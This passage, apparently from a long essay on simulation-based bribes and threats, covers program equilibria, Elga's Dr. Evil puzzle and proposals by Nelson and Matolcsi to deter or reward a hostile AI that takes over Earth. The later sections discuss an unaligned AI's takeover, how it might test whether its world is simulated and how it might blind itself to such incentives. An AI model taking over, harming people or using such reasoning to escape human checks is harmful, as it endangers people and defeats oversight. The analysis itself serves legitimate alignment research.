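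An extorter could demand much more than this. With p close to 1, it could insist on defecting while the other agent cooperates at almost a third of the levels, with both cooperating at the rest. It would then average nearly 3.67 and the other agent barely more than 2. Mutual defection at every level is also an equilibrium.

Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make people better off in practice, because people would have to choose to delegate their decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and would do so only if they expected to gain. This should rule out results that leave someone worse off than not using the device. But it gives little protection against extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, since the victim still gets slightly more than the payoff of 2 from mutual defection.

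### Programs that simulate each other

Players who can read each other's code can cooperate without a joint device. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses the player's move. Two players can secure cooperation by both submitting a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but a single extra space in one copy makes both defect.

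It would be more robust for a program to simulate the other one and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (February 2026), the podcaster Filan asks Oesterheld about his solution, a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, they start nested simulations until one simulation cooperates without starting another, which takes about 1/ε steps on average. Each program that is waiting on a simulation then copies that cooperation in turn, so both players' programs cooperate.

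With the usual payoffs, a player who submits a program that always defects against this one gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 3ε on average. A player whose program cooperates gets 3. Cooperating is therefore better if ε is below 1/3, that is, if the chance of a further simulation is above 2/3, as with the joint device.

The people who submit the programs can reason causally without doubting whether they are in a simulation. Each person's choice of program determines both what the simulations do and what happens in the real game. The programs don't have to reason, since they only follow their code. In this respect, submitting a program resembles the earlier case of an agent that hypnotises itself before anyone copies it.

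Other researchers have proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. These avoid the long chain of simulations, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas anyone with a copy can run it. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that a program that simulates its opponent can still cooperate with one that looks for proofs.

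Oesterheld's original program doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, so new simulations would start faster than old ones ended. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating. This amounts to a joint simulation device without a central operator, and it supports the same wide range of equilibria as a repeated game.

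If each program has only its own random numbers, the range of equilibria is narrower. Suppose two players want to punish a third, Alice, if she defects. One may see her defect in its simulation while the other sees her cooperate in a different one, so they can't coordinate the punishment. If Alice defects only rarely, both are very unlikely to catch her at once. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely on simulation alone can't reach every equilibrium in this setting. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about results that allow so many equilibria, because many of them are very bad for somebody.

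Filan also objects that Oesterheld's program cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, when it could exploit them. Oesterheld replies that an opponent may only appear to cooperate unconditionally. A player could choose at random from a list of programs. The program at the top always cooperates, and each of the others cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one above it. A program that seems to be facing the unconditional cooperator may then be in a simulation run by the next program down, which will defect against it if it defects.

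How seriously to take this possibility depends on who made the opponent. Filan says he wouldn't want to cooperate with his water bottle, and Oesterheld agrees that nobody is likely to be simulating how a program treats a water bottle. Oesterheld would also try to exploit unconditional cooperators in a tournament, because many entrants have thought about the problem for ten minutes and few would submit anything so elaborate. He would be more careful against an opponent written by someone who has published on program games.

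## Threats against copies: Dr. Evil and Nelson's deterrence proposal

Someone who controls a copy of a person can also threaten the copy. In an example from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force has built a replica of the battlestation and put a duplicate of Dr. Evil in it. The duplicate, Dup, has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, but otherwise it will torture him.

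Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so he could ignore the message if he were sure he was the original. Elga argues that he should think it equally likely that he is Dup. His plans aren't worth that much risk of torture, so he should surrender. The reasoning is causal, as with a bribe, because if he is Dup, surrendering will cause the Force to spare him.

Dr. Evil can't use his memories to rule out being Dup, because Dup has the same memories. Elga compares the case with that of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake at 1:00, forget waking, and wake again at 2:00. O'Leary will remember no earlier waking at either time, so his memory doesn't help him tell which time it is. Similarly, Dr. Evil can trust his memories about Dr. Evil's life, but they don't prove that the life was his own.

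### The argument for equal credence

Elga's principle is that if two people in the same possible world are in states they can't tell apart, each should give equal credence to being either. The formula for a target that is certain the simulations exist, q = n/(n + 1), relies on this principle. Elga doesn't extend the principle to people in different possible worlds. If he did, you would have to consider yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be reading this, simply because such a brain is possible.

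To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and that both wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
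2. If he learned that he was the original, it should still be 10%, because the researchers duplicate him either way.
3. If he learned only that *either* the coin landed heads and he is the original *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10%.

By the second claim, tails-and-original is nine times as likely as heads-and-original. By the third, tails-and-duplicate is also nine times as likely as heads-and-original. The two tails situations are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. Heads-and-original gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. Al's credence in being the original is therefore 45% + 5%, or 50%.

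Elga supports the third claim, which is the controversial one, with a case in which the researchers wake only the original if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, and put the other in a coma. Whoever wakes is in the position that the third claim describes. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in this state however it landed. If his memories of being Al were good evidence that he was Al, Al could predict before going to sleep that whoever woke would be confident of heads, even though tails is far more likely.

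Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular. Suppose Al starts out 90% confident that he is the original. There is then a 9% chance that the coin lands heads and he is the original, and a 9% chance that it lands tails and he is the duplicate. So if he wakes in the coma case, his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. These beliefs are consistent. His credence in heads stays at 10% only if he starts out 50% confident that he is the original, which is what Elga wants to prove. Elga replied by email that one could accept the third claim as a premise if it is plausible in its own right. Azhar and colleagues don't find it plausible. They still consider equal credence a reasonable default, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plan.

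The third claim has some independent support. Exactly one person wakes after each toss in the coma case, and over many repetitions nine out of ten of these people would wake after tails. If they all gave heads a probability of 50%, they would be badly calibrated. This makes equal credence more than an arbitrary default, though it doesn't prove that equal credence is correct.

### Weatherson's reply

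Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of the odds. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability that there will be a war in twenty years. Weatherson calls the first kind of proposition risky and the second uncertain, and thinks propositions about who one is are uncertain. Al could then have the same range of credences, say from 0.2 to 0.8, for being the original and for being the duplicate, which would treat the two possibilities alike without giving each a credence of 0.5.

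On this view, Al's credence in heads becomes vague in the coma case, because heads is now true only if he is the original. Weatherson compares this to a bet on a horse race. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, at first gives each number on the die a probability of 1/6. If she then hears that Mack won his bet, she learns that the die landed on two only if horse two won. Since she has no idea how good horse two is, she no longer has a precise probability that the die landed on two.

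Weatherson also argues that equal credence causes problems when there are infinitely many copies. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of Morgan and wipes each one's memory every fifty years. He writes each duplicate's serial number on her left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right, in ink she can't see. Whatever the number on her left leg, infinitely many numbers are larger, so she should be certain that the number on her right leg is larger. But by the same reasoning, whatever the number on her right leg, she should be certain that the number on her left leg is larger. In another of his cases, the possibility of infinitely many copies causes a similar problem even though it has probability zero.

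These puzzles are a good reason not to apply the principle to populations without an upper limit, but they have much less force against a briber that announces exactly nine simulations. The point about uncertainty is harder to avoid, because it applies even when there is only one copy. It leaves Dr. Evil without a clear recommendation, since some of the credences in his range may favour surrender and others defiance, but it doesn't entitle him to be sure that he is the original.

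When a briber runs one simulation, the target should cooperate for any reward above 0.5 if q is 0.8, but only for a reward above 8 if q is 0.2. If q ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, a briber that wants every credence in that range to favour cooperating must therefore offer more than 8, although it gains only 3. Running more simulations may not help, because Weatherson requires the target to treat all the copies alike, but not to become more confident that it is a simulation as their number grows. A threatener can overcome the same vagueness in q by threatening something worse, since it doesn't have to carry out the threat if the target gives in.

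### The brain race

Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same state as him and set to be tortured if it ever surrendered. When the message came, he would think he was probably one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could then make millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a race.

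Elga argues that Dr. Evil cannot rule out being one of the brains by remembering that he made them. Each brain has the same memory, which shows only that Dr. Evil made the brains.

With equal credence, the choice depends on the total punishment each side threatens. If the Force has one duplicate and Dr. Evil has a hundred brains, surrendering exposes a hundred instances to torture and refusing exposes one. If the two sides competed with rewards instead, the side that offered more in total would win and the other would not have to deliver anything. With threats, somebody always gets tortured if both sides keep their word, because one side or the other has promised to punish each choice.

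### Replacing the torture with a reward

Suppose the Force instead promises Dup a life of luxury if he surrenders and ordinary comfort if he doesn't. If Dup would gain as much from luxury as he would lose from torture, Dr. Evil has just as strong a reason to surrender as before.

The two plans are morally very different. Dup remembers plotting to destroy the Earth, but he has never had a bomb, so the threat means being prepared to torture a harmless person to influence someone else. The reward doesn't require this, though it still involves creating a person for the Force's purposes and leaving him in doubt about who he is. That needs some justification, but he has a decent life even if he refuses.

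A successful threat also requires less of the Force than a successful bribe, because the Force has to maintain Dup but doesn't have to provide the luxury. If Dr. Evil refuses, the briber doesn't have to provide the reward, but the threatener has to torture Dup for no benefit or break its word. A causal decision theorist would break its word, just as it would withhold a promised reward after the target had cooperated. Elga avoids this problem by stipulating that the Force never misleads anyone.

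### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using simulation to deter a hostile AI that doesn't exist yet. He imagined people would build either a friendly AI or a rogue one in 2040. The rogue AI's only goal is to finish a certain calculation, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it, which would kill everyone.

Nelson proposed making a public promise now. If the friendly AI comes about, he will ask it to recreate the rogue AI, with the beliefs, goals and observations it would have had, and to run this copy until the copy thinks it is about to decide humanity's fate. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, he will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it reforms and finds a harmless way to calculate, he will let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the internet would know of the promise and couldn't be sure it wasn't the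 copy. In a second version, Nelson promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and to act as if he had made that one.

In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, a 2007 post on his blog, Nelson noted the resemblance to Dr. Evil. He guessed that Elga, if really in Dr. Evil's position, would honestly answer that he wouldn't surrender, but admitted that nobody could test this.

The resemblance is only partial, because Dr. Evil and Dup exist in the same world, whereas Nelson's real rogue AI exists only if the friendly AI failed and its copy only if the friendly AI succeeded. Elga's principle therefore doesn't imply that the rogue AI should consider itself equally likely to be either one. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the rogue outcome and 0.1 to a friendly AI that keeps the promise and runs one simulation, its q is 0.1 whether it is a halfer or a thirder, because each outcome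 contains one instance of it. Nine simulations would raise a thirder's q to 0.5 but leave a halfer's at 0.1.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) identifies this dependence as the proposal's weak point. The rogue AI may doubt that anyone will ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to it, or that it will be able to model the rogue AI.

A low q can still be enough if sparing humanity only slightly reduces the AI's chance of finishing the calculation. Suppose that chance is 99% if it takes over the Earth and 90% if it doesn't. If it attacks humanity, it can finish only if it is real, so its chance of success is 0.99(1 − q). If it spares humanity, its chance is 0.9 whether or not it is real. Sparing humanity is better when q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

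On the subtraction baseline, Nelson's proposal is a bribe, though he called it deterrence. Without the simulation, nobody does the calculation if the friendly AI wins. Switching off the copy therefore doesn't set back the rogue AI's goal, and letting the copy finish advances it. This works because the rogue AI wants an answer, and a simulated computer can produce a real one. It wouldn't work for Matolcsi's AI, which doesn't value simulated paperclips.

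### What could go wrong

Nelson thought his proposal would probably fail but was worth trying given the stakes. In 2007 he wrote that it could fail if the AI destroyed the world before considering whether it was in a simulation, if it reasoned badly about the question, or if its programmers or an evolutionary process had given it a fixed belief that its world is real. He considered the AI irrational in all these cases, because AIs in its position would do better on average if they took seriously the possibility that they were simulated. He also mentioned an AI that makes many simulated copies of itself, which recalls Dr. Evil's brains in vats, and one whose goals forbid it to be swayed by rewards or punishments.

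His longer list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), focuses more on the people making the promise. They might never bother to run the simulation, or might find it too expensive. The simulated AI might escape, or later ethical rules might forbid them to create such a mind. They might also keep a vague promise in a trivial and ineffective way. In 2007, Nelson had tried to limit the expense and the ethical problems with what he called an Open Promise. It would use at most about one part in 100,000 of humanity's future resources and would not require anyone to do anything they thought blatantly unethical, such as inflicting pain on simulated beings.

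Even if people keep the promise, the AI may have other reasons to ignore it. It might give more weight to other possible simulators with different demands. Or it might want as much of the universe as possible, and lose more by making even a small concession than people will give it in return. Nelson adds that humans never change their behaviour because of arguments that they may be simulated, and that powerful AIs might not either.

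Readers who later discussed the proposal objected that a rogue AI might want to do any of countless calculations, so a friendly AI could simulate only a few of the possible rogue AIs, and any particular one could consider itself unlikely to be in the sample. But this underrates random sampling. If a million rogue AIs are equally possible, each had a one-in-a-million chance of being the one that came about in base reality, and has the same chance of being the one that a friendly AI picks to simulate. These equal chances cancel out, so q depends only on how likely a friendly AI was and how many rogue AIs it simulates.

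Some of these readers recast the proposal as cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs, which would all simulate each other. A rogue AI would spare humanity in case a friendly AI was simulating it, and a friendly AI would do the rogue AI's calculation in case a rogue AI was simulating *it*. This version doesn't require anyone to make a promise first. As with Davidson's civilisations, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to deliver the reward, but only if each AI already finds it plausible that others are running such simulations.

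The idea is now usually called anthropic capture. The EA Forum, which cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for it, defines it as a way of controlling an advanced AI that suspects it is in a simulation and so tries to behave as its simulators would reward. An AI can have this suspicion without any promise like Nelson's. Turchin addresses future AIs directly, arguing that they may be in a simulation inside other simulations and that somebody is probably testing whether they are benevolent, so it would be worth spending a millionth of their resources on humanity.

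### Refusing to listen

One critic of Nelson's proposal argued that the AI could defeat it if, before first looking at the outside world, it made itself unable to understand such threats. Anyone who later simulated the AI would find the change already made and have no reason to threaten it. CDT can recommend this, as it can recommend self-hypnosis before the copying, because the change would cause later simulators to leave the AI alone.

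Somebody replied that a threatener might intend to carry out the threat anyway. If the AI foresaw this, it might decide not to blind itself. The table shows the stakes for a target that expects one simulation and counts both instances' payoffs as its own. The threat is to make a simulated defector 10 worse off, and the bribe is a reward of 2.5.

| | Threatener gives up on a blinded target | Threatener carries on regardless | Briber |
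|---|---|---|---|
| **Target listens and cooperates** | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| **Target has blinded itself and defects** | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Against threats alone, the target does better to blind itself if it thinks there is less than a one-in-five chance that the threatener will carry out the threat anyway. The threatener would like the target to think that chance is higher, but it can't warn a target that hasn't yet looked at the outside world. Once it finds that the target is blinded, it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. A target that thinks threateners follow CDT should therefore expect them to give up. So the reply is convincing only if threateners are likely to follow another theory or to have committed themselves in advance.

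The threatener can also start the simulation earlier, before the AI has decided whether to blind itself, and punish the simulated copy if it does, so that blinding counts as defecting. But this influences the real AI only if it suspects such a punishment before it has read anything.

Some people would resist without blinding themselves. One participant in the discussion said they would answer any such threat with "Bring on the torture!", because the threat would be empty if they were real, and if they were simulated, they would willingly suffer so that the original could win. That is consistent for somebody whose copies all care only about what the original achieves, but it doesn't suit Nelson's AI, which wants the answer to its calculation and can get it either in reality or in a simulation. Another participant suggested a milder version in which the target gives simulated outcomes a thousandth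 of the weight of real ones. If q is 0.5, the reward in the basic bribe would then have to exceed 2,000 instead of 2.

A target that counts both instances' payoffs would only lose by blinding itself to a bribe. It would give up 0.5, and a briber that carried on regardless would do it no harm. Nelson's AI would likewise lose its chance of getting the calculation done in a world where the friendly AI had won. Ideally, a target would ignore threats but still listen to offers. If it can't tell them apart without hearing them, it must weigh the 2 it saves on each threat against the 0.5 it loses on each bribe. Assuming threateners give up, it should blind itself if it expects more than one threat for every four bribes.

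A selfish target that knows it is the original *does* have a reason to blind itself to a bribe. Before the Force's message arrives, Dr. Evil is sure who he is and cares about nobody else. If he later accepts a bribe, he will give up his plans and Dup will get the luxury, so he has as much reason to protect himself against an offer as against a threat. Once he has read the message, it is too late, because he may be Dup, in which case refusing would mean losing his own reward. A briber with a selfish target therefore has to keep it from preparing, or start the simulations so early that the target has never been sure it was real.

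## Ten planets for one: Matolcsi's proposal to reward AIs that spare humanity

The only goal of Nelson's hostile AI was to finish a calculation, so rewarding it would take few resources. In September 2024, David Matolcsi proposed an offer for AIs whose goal is to get as much of the universe as they can.

His post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, supposes that humanity one day builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Such an AI is far more capable than people and wants what its makers intended. Humanity could then use a small share of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build a superintelligence. In these simulations, people fail to align the AI and it takes over. If it leaves them alive, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An unaligned AI that took over our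 own world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

### What the AI has to do

The AI may stabilise the world and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, but it must not otherwise harm people. It then has to change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth. Humans must be free to live there for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out.

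The AI has to make this change before it becomes much more intelligent and before it tests whether its world is real. Building successors clever enough to tell that they are in a simulation counts as a test. So does colonising space on a large scale, because the simulators would have to simulate a much bigger world.

Once the AI has modified itself so that it can't harm the humans, it can take the rest of the universe. The further it expands, the more confident it will be that it is not in a simulation, since few simulators would model so large a world. But by then it can no longer go back on the deal. A briber normally needs its target to stay uncertain until it has finished cooperating, which would be hopeless if cooperating took a billion years. Self-modification lets the AI do its part in one early act, while it is still uncertain.

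Matolcsi suggests the following rewards, while stressing that the numbers are made up.

| What the simulated AI does | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alive and free on Earth | 10 planets, minus a deduction in proportion to the number it killed while taking over |
| Also improves Earth in ways the simulators approve of and the inhabitants don't mind | 10 more planets |
| Permanently leaves only some humans alive and free | 2 planets |
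| Kills everyone but runs conscious copies of their minds | 2 planets |
| Harms people regardless, or tests its world first | No planets, but perhaps a server to run on |

The AI could do what it liked with its planets, as long as it didn't torture sentient beings there. The server is for AIs that refuse the offer. Matolcsi wants even these AIs to be better off for having existed, partly on moral grounds and partly so that the proposal doesn't count as a threat.

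Matolcsi proposes different terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival or about some large but finite task. A simulated AI would be certain to survive, or to complete its task, if it handed power to an aligned successor that would protect it. Its chance would be 50% if it only spared humanity and at most 25% if it did neither. Suppose the AI is sure to survive if it is real, and thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Its overall chance of survival is then 100% if it hands over power, 75% if it only spares humanity and at most 62.5% if it does neither.

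### When ten planets are enough

By sparing humanity, a paperclip maximiser loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If it trusts the simulators to pay, it should spare humanity when

10q > 1 − q

or when q is above 1/11, about 9%. It can think it is very probably real and still accept.

Its q depends on how likely it thinks humans were to succeed at alignment. Let s be that probability, and suppose that a successful civilisation runs n simulations of AIs like this one. The real AI exists only if humans failed, so a thirder's q is sn/(sn + 1 − s) and the condition becomes

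10 · s · n > 1 − s

If the AI gives humans a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a hundred simulations are enough, at a cost of 1,000 planets. As with Nelson's rogue AI, extra simulations wouldn't raise a halfer's q, so each one would have to earn more than 999 planets. (These formulas follow from the set-up and are not in the post.)

Matolcsi expects the successful civilisation to work out how likely it was to succeed and to set the payments and number of simulations accordingly.

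### Why run the simulations at all?

Several commenters thought the simulations were unnecessary. Humans who succeeded at alignment could predict what an unaligned AI would do in a world where they had failed, and use some of their own planets for its purposes if it would have spared them. An AI that accepts acausal trade would keep its side of this bargain without being simulated. Such an AI would also be indifferent to whether humans gave ten planets to each of a million simulations or ten million planets to one.

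Matolcsi agrees, but he isn't confident that the first AI to take over will accept acausal trade. He thinks it may well follow something like CDT, which he believes is common among humans. One commenter disputed that CDT is common among humans, citing how people respond to threats. Running the simulations would probably take few resources compared with the rewards, so Matolcsi would run many of them in case a high probability of being simulated sways the AI more than a large reward. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that humans would need simulations anyway to predict the AI.

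The critics are right that only the total payment matters to a thirder, as in the basic bribe. But bribing a causal decision theorist requires at least one simulation, because otherwise its q is 0.

### Could humans have succeeded?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in an earlier post that decision theory wouldn't persuade an unaligned AI to spare humanity. In its comments, he raised three objections to a proposal that Matolcsi considers equivalent to his own.

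One objection is that humans may have had almost no chance of success. Somebody who gives humanity a 20% chance needn't think that it succeeds in 20% of the branches into which the universe splits on the Everett interpretation. The outcome might already be almost completely settled, without anyone knowing which way. Suppose success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds. Humans would then succeed in one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 10²²·⁶. Soares estimated that even if the survivors traded away all their matter, they would struggle to secure a single star for the humans in the other branches.

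Matolcsi replied that the branches could start two hundred years ago instead of in the present, as long as some civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same proposal went on to succeed. Soares answered that survivors whose history diverged from ours long ago would have far more doomed populations to help and less reason to care about us. But there would also be more survivors, so, as Matolcsi said, the important number is the ratio of worlds that succeed to worlds that fail.

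He and another participant also questioned whether anyone who believed the figure of 2⁷⁵ should be working on AI safety. If Soares's life's work reduces the risk by one part in ten billion, then a single quantum coincidence before he was born could have changed the odds by about that much, by leading to a different child. Seventy-five coincidences should then change the odds by far more than 1 in 10²²·⁶.

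Soares replied that the figure marked the point at which survivors would have too little to trade for a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate of the odds. He did think the odds were at least that bad for people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching. He agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save Earth if they started fifty years ago, but guessed that if Earth is doomed, saving it now would take more than 75.

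The AI's decision depends on its own estimate of s, and a young AI may be as unsure as people are about how hard alignment was. Matolcsi suggests ways to keep it unsure. Humans could simulate civilisations less competent than their own, so that an AI among incompetent people would suspect that more capable people are simulating it. They could also make some simulated universes smaller than the real one, so that the AI would suspect its simulators have much more to give.

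Matolcsi considers tampering with the simulated AIs' reasoning to make them underestimate humanity's chances of success, so that a real AI couldn't trust its own low estimate. He isn't sure this would be ethical. If the chances really were that low, the tampering would also trick the AI into a deal that is bad for it on average, although he insists that the AIs should gain from the deal.

This objection is a problem for Matolcsi and Nelson because the people who would give the reward exist only in worlds where the AI didn't take over. It doesn't apply when the target knows the briber exists, as with the other player in a prisoner's dilemma.

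### The cost of a year's delay

The AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing humanity. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach as the universe expands. Those three galaxies are about one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

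Other civilisations might also be expanding towards us and take some of the matter before the AI does. Matolcsi reasons that if they were common, they would have reached Earth already, so the nearest is probably at least 100 million light years away. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach by waiting a year.

Ten planets would be too little for an AI that expects to lose three galaxies, so Matolcsi proposes that the simulators find out how much each AI expects to lose and offer significantly more. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one ten-millionth of humanity's resources. That is again ten times the AI's loss, so the break-even q is still 1/11.

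The table shows how much successful civilisations would have to give in total to persuade a thirder, assuming they control as much of the universe as the AI would.

| Probability that humans succeed (s) | Total payment if the AI loses one planet | Total payment if the AI loses one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1% | 99 planets | about 1 part in a million |
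| One in a million | about a million planets | about 1% of everything |
| One in a billion | about a billion planets | ten times everything |

If humans had only a one-in-a-billion chance of success, they could therefore compensate the AI for giving up a planet but not for a year's delay. Matolcsi acknowledges the trade becomes difficult at those odds.

He also suggests the AI may lose little from the delay. It could build its factories on Mars, and it would be wise to spend time making sure it can control its successors before sending them to distant galaxies. One commenter thought most of the loss would come from the risk that, while the AI holds back, somebody builds a hostile rival or an asteroid destroys it.

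The offer gives people little protection during the takeover. An AI that kills many people loses part of its ten-planet reward if it is simulated, but this matters much less to it than a better chance of winning the whole universe if it is real. Matolcsi quotes with approval an estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

Under Matolcsi's list of rewards, the AI could also avoid the delay by scanning everyone's brain, using up the Earth immediately and running the copies later, which would earn it two planets. The reward for leaving people physically alive therefore has to exceed the reward for copying them by at least what the AI would lose by waiting.

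The loss that the bribe has to cover is unusually hard to estimate, because a small delay at the start leaves the AI with much less later.

### Guessing what the AI wants

Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer. One unaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and survivors would struggle to work out which kind had killed people in other branches. Matolcsi answered that the objection doesn't apply to simulations, because the simulators can see what each simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly.

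Soares then reformulated the objection, arguing that the survivors would still have to decide which AIs to simulate, and that most of the AIs that seemed plausible to them would almost never arise in reality. He compared this with a box of gas that started compressed in one corner and has since spread out. Anyone can describe a plausible current arrangement of the molecules, but it is very hard to find one that would return to that corner if time ran backwards. A real AI might therefore be confident that nobody had simulated it.

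But the AI is no better than the simulators at judging which AIs really arise. Suppose it knows only that half of all civilisations succeed and that each successful one runs two simulations of an AI takeover. It should then assign a 2/3 chance to being simulated. Learning its maker's name or the strength of gravity on its planet doesn't change its q, because those details are equally unlikely whether it is simulated or real, as they were for Nelson's rogue AIs.

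Matolcsi and Soares began to draw up a $100 bet on the question, to be decided by judges. While they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was wrong. Simulators could avoid inventing AIs altogether by watching for real aliens about to release an unaligned AI and intervening afterwards.

Soares still thought this made the simulation unnecessary. An advanced civilisation could instead offer any unaligned AI it met a star for a copy of the AI's makers. An AI that expected such offers would keep copies to sell. A causal decision theorist would accept this deal because it is an ordinary purchase. However, the AI only has to store some data to make the sale, and need not leave anyone alive on Earth. Matolcsi would run simulations as well, because they could still influence an AI that had found no buyers within reach.

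### Signs that the world is real

Any simulation bribe fails if the target can tell that it is the original. Matolcsi thinks the AI is unlikely to be able to tell, because the simulators control everything it sees and could interfere with its thinking, and it can't know what physics or computing power exists outside. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the simulators could set aside real planets where life would evolve under artificial stars, and watch with tiny robots until somebody built an AI.

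One commenter argued that an ideal reasoner could still be sure it was real, because simulators would be very unlikely to produce exactly the world it saw. The commenter admitted that this relied on the AI being able to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi's simulators would only have to fool a young AI that had not yet changed its own code.

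Matolcsi's ethical rules are more likely to give the AI evidence about whether it is in a simulation. He wants every being in the simulations to end up glad to have existed. Ideally, the simulated people would not be conscious, or volunteers from outside would play them. Otherwise, the simulators would give them an afterlife good enough to make up for any suffering. But a volunteer couldn't play the AI, and if the simulators refused to create conscious AIs, any conscious AI would know that it was real. Matolcsi therefore accepts that the simulated AIs may be conscious and that the simulators would have obligations to them.

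But Matolcsi wouldn't simulate an AI that was constantly miserable and could never be glad it existed. If somebody built such an AI in base reality, it could work out that people like him would never have simulated it, so it would have no reason to spare anyone. He thinks this is unlikely and would rather accept the risk than simulate one.

He is more worried about AIs with goals that humans couldn't in good conscience help to achieve, and suggests looking for a compromise with them. An AI that loved fox-hunting, for example, might get thirty planets on which to hunt robot foxes with no feelings, instead of ten with real foxes. If no compromise is possible, the AI can expect nothing in return for sparing people. A briber with fewer scruples wouldn't have either problem.

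### Rival simulators

The AI may also think that somebody else is simulating it and wants something different. Matolcsi concedes that if there were too many possible simulators, the AI might ignore them all or obey one that was hostile to humans. But he doubts that many others would be as likely to simulate this moment in history as a successful humanity would.

Matolcsi's proposal can work even if the AI thinks many other simulators might be running it, because it only has to compare the chance that humans are simulating it with the chance that it is real. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.2 to being simulated by humans, 0.1 to being real, and 0.7 to being simulated by others whose wishes it can't guess. By sparing humanity, it expects to gain two planets and lose a tenth of one. The unknown simulators don't affect this unless they are more likely to reward it for harming people than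 for sparing them.

Other simulators might offer competing rewards. One commenter asked why a successful paperclip maximiser wouldn't simulate other young AIs and reward those that switched to making paperclips. Matolcsi replied that humans would be hard to outbid, because many of them would give up a whole galaxy to save the Earth, while few other simulators would have any special interest in it.

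Another commenter asked whether the same logic meant people should be kind to crows, in case crows' descendants had taken over another universe and were simulating us. Matolcsi thought this scenario much less likely, because no crow 50 million years ago feared losing a war with primates or wished for a way to protect its family if it lost. Many humans who survived the arrival of AI would remember fearing that they would lose to it.

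The hostile AI could also be a rival simulator. After taking over the universe, it might run so many simulations of its younger self that the young AI would think it was probably in one of them. This wouldn't help a paperclip maximiser, because it would have turned its planets into paperclips anyway and so couldn't offer them to its younger self as a reward. Simulations without a reward would lower the probabilities the young AI assigns to being real and to being simulated by humans, but wouldn't change the ratio between them.

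The plan might work for an AI that cares only about its own survival, because a simulator can offer each copy a long life. Matolcsi admits he doesn't know whether such an AI would choose it over handing power to humans. Like Dr. Evil's brains in vats, the copies would give the AI a reason to hold out.

If the target doesn't know who is simulating it, rivals can interfere with any bribe. In the basic bribe, the target knew that the other player was running the simulations.

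### Who would pay?

Unlike the briber in the prisoner's dilemma, a civilisation that has aligned its own AI gains nothing when the target cooperates, because the people the target spares live in a world it can't reach.

Soares's remaining objection was that the survivors might prefer to use the planets themselves. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since people can enjoy more together than apart. Matolcsi agrees that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the most total welfare and would have to give up ten planets to save one.

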